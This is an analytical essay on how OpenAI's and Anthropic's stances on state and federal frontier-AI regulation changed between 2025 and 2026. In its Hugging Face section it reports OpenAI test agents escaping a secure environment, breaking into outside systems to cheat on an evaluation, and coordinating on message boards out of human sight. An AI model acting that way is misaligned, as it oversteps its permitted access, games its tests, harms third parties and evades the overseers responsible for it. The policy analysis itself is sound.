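OpenAI then supported a state bill. In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a Wired report that the company was backing Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced in February.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as Cunningham introduced it, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", in which a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing.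 Wired estimated that this would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to PPC Land.

To get the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol, followed it until release, and published a report on the model's test results. Two exceptions make this easier:

- A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated.
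- A developer with a similar protocol already in place also qualifies by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, the two routes Lehane had suggested to Newsom.

The resemblance to Lehane's letter doesn't prove that OpenAI drafted the bill, but it helps to explain why OpenAI liked it.

Suppose a lab runs a careless test for biological risks, follows its published protocol and releases a model that helps someone spread a pathogen. If 150 people die, their families have to show that the lab was reckless, not just negligent, to win. If 60 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the harm is too small to be "critical", so the shield does not apply and the families can sue for negligence. Under the bill's text, the lab is therefore better protected in the larger disaster. This is probably an accident of drafting, since other bills use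 a similar definition to decide which harms deserve extra duties.

The bill also differs from a transparency law such as SB 53 because a developer that publishes nothing loses the shield but does not violate the bill. The only violation in the bill is giving the attorney general false or misleading information about a federal agreement.

The best defence of this arrangement is that it gives companies a reason to publish. Courts have little experience of deciding when a developer should pay for a stranger's crime, and a lab facing unlimited damages might prefer to write down as little as possible about the dangers it has found. A safe harbour for honest disclosure reduces the fear of damages. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 had taken the opposite approach, under which a weak protocol would have made a lab more likely to pay damages. SB 3444 would test whether a lab followed its protocol before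 release, but not whether the protocol was adequate.

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444 resembles its earlier requests. In its March filing, it proposed that labs cooperating with Washington receive protection from state rules and lawsuits. In its letter to Newsom, it proposed that cooperation with Washington or Brussels satisfy California's requirements. Under SB 3444, such cooperation would help a lab meet the conditions for immunity. The bill would lapse once federal rules imposed overlapping requirements, even if those rules included no shield. It was still in committee on 22 May (BillTrack50, 2026).

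### Had OpenAI learned anything new since 2023?

OpenAI gave several reasons for its requests, and some rested on better evidence than others.

**Experience of deployment.** Altman came closest to explaining his change of mind in his remark to Schatz about how the world works. He told other senators that OpenAI had released products in stages for almost five years so that people could get used to them. By then, more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and none of OpenAI's models had caused a catastrophe. This is evidence that the company could release models of that kind without a licence, but it is weaker evidence about the more capable models for which he had originally wanted licences.

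Altman drew his most concrete lesson from Europe. He told Sen. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OpenAI staff joked about launching features everywhere except the EU because of the "long process before a model can go out". But the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so the delays he described in May probably came from other laws, such as privacy laws, or from OpenAI's own caution about them.

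OpenAI had stronger evidence for one of Altman's own licensing triggers when he opposed prior approval than when he proposed it. In 2023 he named help with biological agents as a capability that might trigger licensing. In February 2025, in the safety report on its deep research tool, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. That July, as a precaution, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability.

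**Competition with China.** The new development was the January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lehane argued that it showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", though he described R1 as at best on par with several American models. Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal", but he also thought the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". Senators at the hearing put the lead at between two and six months.

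If those figures are right, a two-month review before release could use up between a third of the lead and all of it. Labs would keep training their next models during the review, so they would lose ground mainly in products and customers, and less in research. This is a serious argument against slow licensing but a much weaker one against a law like SB 53, because a lab can publish a safety plan without delaying a release. The argument was not entirely new, since Altman had warned the Senate about China at the hearing where he proposed the licensing agency.

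OpenAI was asking for relief only from rules on frontier model security. In March 2025 no state had enacted a frontier safety law, so the company was not yet complying with anything like 50 sets of frontier rules. SB 1047 had shown that such a law could get through a large legislature, so OpenAI had reason to worry about the future. Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills that March, and by August OpenAI was referring to about 1,000, but most bills fail, and most of those that pass deal with matters such as deepfakes or hiring.

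States can also fix a patchwork of laws without Congress. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer that followed another state's substantially similar safety law would count as compliant. If every state adopted that clause, a lab might need to comply with only one state's law.

OpenAI argued that states lacked the expertise to test AI models. Lehane told Newsom that federal and European bodies could do testing "that a state simply cannot do", because it required classified information and national-security knowledge. Kwon had made a similar argument against SB 1047. Since 2023, the federal government had set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and became CAISI in June 2025. However, SB 53 required labs to publish what they were doing and did not require California to test models. The argument that federal experts are the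 right people to test dangerous models also supports making federal tests compulsory, which OpenAI did not propose in March.

### Preemption without a replacement

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, was puzzled that OpenAI wanted preemption without proposing a framework to replace the state rules. His objection carries more weight because he is a critic of state regulation. He joined the White House science office in the spring of 2025 and helped write the Action Plan, so he was also close to the people OpenAI was trying to persuade. Congress normally preempts state rules when it has decided how to deal with a problem and does not want the states to interfere, but in its March filing OpenAI wanted state rules preempted before Congress had decided anything.

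OpenAI could reply that it had proposed a voluntary framework, and that labs were already working with the AI Safety Institute on that basis. The institute had learned about models that no state inspector would have seen. The White House had also asked for ideas on removing barriers, so the submission was a poor place to draft a safety law. These replies explain why OpenAI left duties out of that document, but not why it proposed none in the Senate two months later, when Altman was invited several times to say what the light federal framework should contain.

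In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its thinking on safety. The company described its staged release of GPT-2, an early model it held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of treating a system with outsized caution relative to its power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and left OpenAI in late 2024 after six years in policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared lessons at each step, so the release was an early example of the approach the company claimed to have learned later. He worried that OpenAI was demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could justify slowing down.

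OpenAI can reply that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Brundage accepted that it would probably have been fine, but thought caution was still reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew that. His argument is stronger. Much of the argument from deployment experience depends on treating past caution as a mistake because nothing went wrong.

OpenAI's post on the Newsom letter is open to a similar complaint. The company wrote that it "has consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines, and cited Altman's recent testimony. It has preferred federal rules since 2023, but the post doesn't mention that it moved from supporting a federal licence, which Washington could revoke, to supporting a federal partnership, which a lab could leave. Lehane also told Newsom that OpenAI was a non-profit dedicated to "building AI that benefits all of humanity". In May, Altman had said the mission was to "ensure"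 that AGI benefits everyone, which leaves more room for asking governments to restrain the company.

### Politics and money in the same months

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was in power when Altman changed his message. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood. These explanations are hard to separate because the political and commercial changes happened at about the same time. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. At the end of March, OpenAI agreed a funding round of up to $40 billion, and its annualised revenue more than tripled during the year. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from a delayed release,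 and it needed the goodwill of a president who disliked regulation.

Some of the shift came before the change of administration. On a podcast in May 2024, Altman still favoured an international agency to oversee safety tests of the most powerful systems, but he was nervous about regulatory overreach. Kwon's letter against SB 1047 followed that August. The change of administration can't explain either statement, though it may explain why OpenAI felt able to go further seven months later and ask for federal law to displace the states' rules. But by then OpenAI's annualised revenue was also three times what it had been at the end of 2023.

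## Why did OpenAI call for binding federal rules in 2026?

In April 2026 OpenAI still supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected labs from negligence lawsuits after a catastrophe. On 9 September it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. A Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, linked the request to cases in which AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But OpenAI had already proposed binding federal rules on 2 June, so the break-in can explain only part of the change.

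### Dropping the liability shield

Anthropic backed a stricter rival to SB 3444, SB 3261, which later became SB 315. Fortune (2026) reported in April that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's injury, death or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

*OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) dates OpenAI's withdrawal to 12 May. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (reproduced from Transformer in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national safety rules. OpenAI had stayed silent about the safe harbour, which some people took as an endorsement.

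This explanation is hard to accept for April, because SB 3444 would have required almost nothing without the safe harbour. OpenAI had also asked the White House for liability protections a year earlier.

OpenAI gave up little by abandoning a bill that experts expected to fail. Endorsing SB 315 in the same testimony was a bigger step, because that bill requires outside audits. According to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI had never before backed mandatory third-party audits in state legislation. New York's RAISE Act originally required them, but legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected.

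Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before along with Calvin himself, had expected the company to push Illinois to follow California and New York and leave out the audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, and that OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after a reactive and haphazard period.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI called its new strategy reverse federalism. Large states would pass similar safety laws, which would work as a national standard until Congress adopted one. Lehane explained the plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, published on 20 May. He had modelled it on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy, which won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress never passed one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly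 because they did not let people sue over violations.

Lehane said OpenAI had started with California, New York and Illinois because all three are Democratic states inclined to regulate, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass. He also called their governors "incredibly important", since a governor can worry about losing AI business in a way that a single legislator may not. Calvin said OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken California's bills and had pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring the RAISE Act close to California's law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

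Lehane also told Politico that the states were creating "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". That description partly fits Altman's 2023 proposals but not the March 2025 filing.

The plan depends on states not going much further than one another. On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed the essential elements as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that adding more would risk "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts. Reverse federalism could therefore limit state laws as well as spread them. But the standard had already risen once, since Lehane now counted Illinois's audits among the essentials.

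OpenAI also hired staff to support the strategy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported in September that the company's new state policy staff included a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House and would cover the Southeast. Politico had questioned whether Lehane, a former Democratic strategist, could win over Republican states.

### The June blueprint

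OpenAI dated its federal proposal 2 June, a few days after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), usually called the blueprint, the company proposed that Congress build on the three state laws and require frontier developers to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, namely cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of its own successors), then add safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable;
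- publish a safety framework and reports on how they test models and decide to release them, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their framework and the law;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
- protect employees who report severe risks or safety failures from retaliation.

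OpenAI proposed "enforceable consequences" for companies that broke the transparency, reporting and safety rules, but did not name any. It also opposed blanket safe harbours in liability law, three weeks after disowning the one in SB 3444.

The main addition to the state laws was a federal test. Once CAISI, the government's testing body, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but OpenAI said CAISI should not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

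This was far more than OpenAI had offered in 2025 but less than Altman had proposed in 2023, which was an agency that could refuse licences. It also went beyond the Trump administration's order of the same day, under which labs would give the government access to models voluntarily. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do it.

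OpenAI also proposed that outside assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine the largest developers, including their internal use of powerful models and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under another proposal, federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This might give labs some commercial reason to undergo testing, since those that skipped it would lose government customers.

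In return, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would still control other matters, such as protections for children and electricity policy. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) repeated its support for preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place".

### Could the states lose their laws before the federal system works?

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the blueprint provision by provision. Her main worry in Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which shares the blueprint's title, was that Congress could cancel state laws such as California's SB 53, which is already in force, before the federal replacement could work. Preemption can take effect on the day Congress passes a statute, but the federal duties depend on things that nobody has built yet,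 including evaluation methods, ways to measure recursive self-improvement, and a pool of qualified auditors.

Whether Khan's gap would arise depends on what OpenAI meant by a framework being "in place". If it meant that CAISI and the auditors were already operating, there would be no gap. If it meant that Congress had passed the law, the gap could last for years, because OpenAI wanted CAISI to take on new duties gradually.

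The gap would affect some duties more than others. Khan thought the publication rules could start quickly, because Congress could copy them from SB 53 and the labs already publish such documents. But a federal law could cancel Illinois's audit requirement immediately, before the common standards and certified assessors needed for federal audits were in place. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement took effect. OpenAI would lose little by agreeing to this, unless it wanted relief from the state laws sooner.

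Khan described the CAISI test as closer to advice than to a condition for release. If Congress gave CAISI 60 days for each evaluation, and three labs submitted models in the same week when it had staff for only two evaluations, the third model could go on sale on day 61 without a completed government test. Khan suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission to release. She estimated that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thought the agency would struggle to match the labs' pay for scarce experts.

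She accepted that barring the government from blocking releases protects against censorship by a single official. Her objection was strongest for catastrophes, since damages paid afterwards would not undo a biological attack.

The audits have a similar weakness. The auditor would check whether a lab followed its own framework, so it might not catch a lab that had written a weak one or redacted too much of its report. The lab would also choose and pay the auditor, as in Illinois. Khan asked why the government should not assess the labs itself, since there are only about five. OpenAI's plan for a new industry of certified assessors makes more sense if the number of developers and models grows quickly.

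She found that OpenAI had left important terms undefined, including "severe risk", on which the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions rely. Which state laws survive would depend on the phrase "the same frontier safety risks", which courts would have to define if Congress didn't. Federal officials have spent four years trying to settle what counts as a reportable incident under a 2022 cybersecurity law. The test design also poses a risk, because CAISI would write the methods but would work with the labs and rely on their measurements.

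Some of these complaints are unfair because this is a nine-page policy paper, not a bill, and OpenAI said it expected others to work out the details. But OpenAI described the preemption clearly enough for Congress to act on, while leaving much of the work on the duties for later.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, the day after Lehane's warning about policy creep. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure test environment and exploited a vulnerability at Hugging Face, apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The agents had coordinated through message boards without human involvement.

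OpenAI's June blueprint would not have required the company to report the Hugging Face break-in. It proposed compulsory incident reports only for deployed models, and a CAISI test only before public release. The models involved were still being tested inside the company. The periodic assessments might still have found weak monitoring.

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the previous year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The team wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. In September Lehane added that if a company's models break into an organisation's systems during development or testing and materially access, alter or damage them, the company should promptly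 notify that organisation.

The notice rule could have been awkward for OpenAI. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and company officials knew for weeks but kept it quiet. The rule would probably have required OpenAI to tell the site's owner promptly. It might not have covered other sites that agents used to exchange messages without bypassing any security controls.

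### The September call

On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted the rules to depend on what models can do and to apply only to the few well-funded labs at the frontier. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar".

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, an AFP report, called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. That is fair compared with OpenAI's position in 2025. But OpenAI had proposed most of the federal duties three months earlier, and Lehane pointed to the blueprint as the way to achieve them. The newer parts were the urgency, the rules on monitoring and notice, and the idea that governments should agree on when AI development must slow or stop. Lehane did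 not say who would enforce such a decision, and under the blueprint CAISI could only recommend changes to a model.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Of the other two, one deals with chatbots for children and the other with screening orders for synthetic genes to guard against biological weapons. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". AFP reported that the company had lobbied against some of them.

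All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the endorsement. OpenAI's support came too late to help the bills through committee, though it might have mattered if Newsom had been undecided. In the same post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but he left out the company's earlier lobbying against it.

Lehane was less definite about Congress. He expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not endorse the FRONTIER Act or any other federal bill by name. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, a power OpenAI had declined to give CAISI. On 29 September OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord. This was consistent with Lehane's post, in which he had written that industry standards should add to binding rules, not replace them.

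### What changed between 2025 and 2026?

| Subject | 2025 | June 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release once CAISI is ready; CAISI cannot block | Same, plus shared limits on when development should slow or stop |
| Published safety plans | No duty proposed | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Outside audits | No duty proposed | Yearly | Also supports California's rules for auditors and assessors |
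| Incidents | Voluntary sharing with the government | Mandatory reports for deployed models | Also monitoring and notice during development |
| Liability | Protections for labs that cooperate | No blanket safe harbour | No new request |
| State frontier laws | Preempt for labs that cooperate | Preempt once a federal framework is in place | States should continue until Congress acts |

OpenAI's position on preemption hardly changed, since the blueprint would displace much the same state laws as the March 2025 filing would have. The September post does not mention preemption, but Lehane presented the blueprint, which includes it, as OpenAI's federal plan. The obligations OpenAI would accept in exchange grew from almost nothing to a substantial list.

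Accepting federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws may still favour OpenAI. SB 53 already required it to publish a framework and report incidents, and Illinois had passed an audit requirement. A federal law repeating those duties would add little to OpenAI's costs and would stop states from adding stricter ones. The CAISI test and the periodic assessments would be new. Trahan's November proposal would leave stricter state laws standing, so OpenAI would take on the federal duties without the relief from state laws it wanted in return.

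### Which explanations fit the dates?

The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits OpenAI's August request to California, since OpenAI asked for monitoring at the same stage where its own monitoring had failed. It also helps explain why Lehane warned states about policy creep in July but endorsed four more California bills eight weeks later. It cannot explain OpenAI's withdrawal from SB 3444, its support for audits in Illinois or the June blueprint.

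Lehane attributed the call to the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI had evidence of that jump by September. In August it had warned that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it had paused some internal work until it could add stronger controls. The explanation is weaker for the spring. Anthropic's Mythos had raised concern about AI hacking, but OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April and disowned the bill's main provision in May, and models did not change that much in a month. Rising capabilities also had not always moved OpenAI towards regulation. It sent its 2025 letter to Newsom only weeks after giving ChatGPT agent a precautionary biological rating.

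Staff protest better explains OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SB 3444. Transformer reported that employees had expressed disappointment about the bill and raised concerns about OpenAI's policy actions with the global affairs team. OpenAI dropped its support within weeks. But outside critics were attacking the bill at the same time, so it is hard to know which group mattered more. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Staff objections to a liability shield also wouldn't explain a detailed plan to rebuild CAISI.

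The collapse of preemption in Congress best explains reverse federalism, and Lehane came close to saying so. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, describes reverse federalism as the backup after the administration struggled to get full preemption through Congress in late 2025. The federal government was no more reliable in May 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reports that, the day after Lehane's interview appeared, Trump cancelled the planned signing of an order on voluntary model reviews.

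The moratorium's failure in Congress also helps explain the larger offer. Senators had refused to cancel state laws without getting anything in return, so anyone who still wanted preemption needed to propose a federal law worth having. Lehane wrote in July that including the states' approaches in a federal bill should make a single national regime easier to establish.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested in May that the company "may have seen which way the wind is blowing". The state endorsements support this view, since OpenAI backed SB 315 shortly before it passed and the California bills after they had passed. The mandatory CAISI test in its proposal fits less well, because no state law contained one and the White House was asking only for voluntary access. The test is the best evidence in the 2026 record that OpenAI moved further than its circumstances forced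 it to, though the concession is limited because the test cannot stop a release.

Public opinion was one of Lehane's stated reasons. He told Politico that relatively strong rules could help stop or reverse growing opposition to AI, and that a government role "gives confidence to the public". In September he argued that technical leadership would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to use it. This is a commercial reason for regulation, though a company can also believe that the danger is real. Because public opposition had been building gradually, it does not easily explain the timing of any particular decision.

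OpenAI filed confidentially for its stock market listing in June, within about two weeks of publishing the blueprint. Investors would probably welcome a single national rule, and even more so a test that has a deadline and cannot block a product. They would also have wanted a liability shield, but OpenAI had just given that up. The listing therefore better explains why OpenAI's proposal was limited than why OpenAI made one.

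Critics close to the White House told AFP that the large labs want rules to protect their dominance. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about the August request. OpenAI can afford monitoring staff, technology and review committees more easily than a new company can. OpenAI itself told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs.

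Lehane's answer was to limit the rules to a handful of frontier labs. OpenAI may have been more concerned with its existing rivals than with startups. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make Google, Anthropic and xAI bear similar costs. Kimura thought the rules could give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary.

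## How did Anthropic's terms for supporting regulation change?

Anthropic accepted that Congress might override state safety laws, but it kept changing how strong the federal law had to be first. In June 2025, a law requiring labs to publish their safety plans would have been enough. By June 2026, Anthropic also wanted outside evaluators and some government power to stop a dangerous model. In October 2026, it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws in return for less than it had asked for in June. OpenAI's position on preemption hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, though it became willing to accept more duties.

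### Transparency first

Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation* on 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It urged governments to act within eighteen months. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to publish safety policies like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, along with test results for each new generation of models, and it wanted some way to check that these documents were accurate. It preferred a federal law but thought Congress might be too slow and that states might have to act first.

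The post was urgent because models were improving quickly. The best model solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems in October 2023 and 49% a year later. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that models might pose serious cyber and biological risks within two or three years, and it now thought those risks were much closer.

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic replied a week before OpenAI. It mainly wanted the government to get better at testing models for national-security dangers, and it asked for neither preemption nor protection from lawsuits.

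In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the Senate's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the dangers they find. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he compared such tests to wind tunnel trials for aircraft and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no federal law required it.

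Amodei also accepted that a federal transparency standard could then supersede state laws. He objected to cancelling state laws without replacing them. He asked for little, since Congress could have ended state regulation of frontier safety by requiring what the three leading labs were already doing.

Critics who wanted lighter regulation thought even this left the states too much room to regulate in the meantime. Reason quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt, who argued that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and could make models harder to understand, though he thought a national transparency rule was "absolutely the way to go". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. He was right about some of the bills, and within a year Anthropic was supporting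 a state bill with compulsory audits.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported its reasoning that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, noted Anthropic's own argument that the bill would only formalise what it and other labs already did. Anthropic added that without a law, companies might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety and openness. In other words, it wanted the law to stop its rivals, and perhaps itself, from abandoning existing practice.

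Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This is a generous description of its role in New York. When legislators there passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had no official position and worried about the effect of large fines on smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law in December, after Governor Hochul had agreed to sign a revised version. Amodei called all three laws transparency legislation, but the Illinois law requires outside audits, so Anthropic had already supported more than transparency when he announced in June 2026 that it was time to go further.

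### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic meanwhile loosened its own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for the model it was building. A rewritten version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

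Anthropic reasoned that a lab that stopped alone would leave the frontier to developers with weaker safeguards, which could make the world less safe. It also thought Washington had shown little interest in safety rules. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023, when it made the pledge and already had competitors. Since then, more than two years of setting an example had not persuaded Congress to pass safety rules for every lab. The company was also growing very quickly, so a pause would have cost it far more.

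SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent the change. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them rewrite a framework if they publish the new version with a justification. The change thus showed the main weakness of the transparency laws Anthropic supported, which can expose a lab that breaks its commitments but can't stop it from weakening them.

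The revision also made regulation more important to Anthropic's safety case, because the company will slow down only if its competitors do, and regulation could require them to.

### The Advanced AI Framework

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals aimed mainly at Congress, and Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* alongside it. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

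The FRONTIER Act, released the following month, set a computing threshold ten times higher than that of Anthropic's framework, but its financial thresholds for audits were lower. A lab that trained a model with 10²⁶·⁵ operations, earned $100 million a year and had spent $400 million on AI in each of the past three years would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would not cover that lab at all, because it falls below both financial thresholds. The framework's exemption for smaller labs favours newcomers, which counts against the theory that Anthropic wrote it to keep them out.

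The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall level of risk every six months. They would also have to report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to adopt the same deadline instead of 72 hours.

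The section on independent evaluation goes furthest beyond existing law. Within six months of a law passing, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and ask questions. It would publish its own view of the risks, including any disagreement with the developer.

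Suppose a lab concludes from weak tests that its new model gives no real help to someone making a pathogen. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the yearly auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own safety framework and the law. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would check whether the lab's conclusion was right, and could say publicly that it was wrong. The lab would still choose its evaluator, and Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to labs at random.

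The framework then describes how a government agency might stop a model. It could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

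The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, the agency would have no grounds to intervene if government scientists thought a model was dangerous but a competent evaluator disagreed.

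Anthropic called all of this "possible approaches", separate from its recommended provisions, and said policymakers could start with something lighter. Amodei was firmer in his essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". He wanted AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

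Anthropic's framework is weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, which is a form of licensing. Anthropic's framework would not require approval before a release, and its evaluators would instead review a lab's risk reports regularly. In July 2023 Amodei had told the US Senate that new models should have to pass outside tests before the public could use them. The 2026 framework is far stricter than the transparency laws of 2025, but in this respect it is milder than his original position.

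Anthropic also set stricter conditions for supporting preemption. Under the framework, Congress should not displace state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, preemption would cover only the functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

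This condition is ambiguous. Anthropic had presented the framework as a menu of options, the strongest of which is the power to block a model. A bill with outside evaluation but only a weak blocking power could be defended as one choice from the menu, or rejected for lacking the strongest option. This ambiguity became important in October.

### Did Mythos change the argument?

Amodei supported going beyond transparency because he believed the risks had become definite. He argued that while their form was still unclear, transparency would produce evidence that legislators could then use to write rules addressing the risks it revealed.

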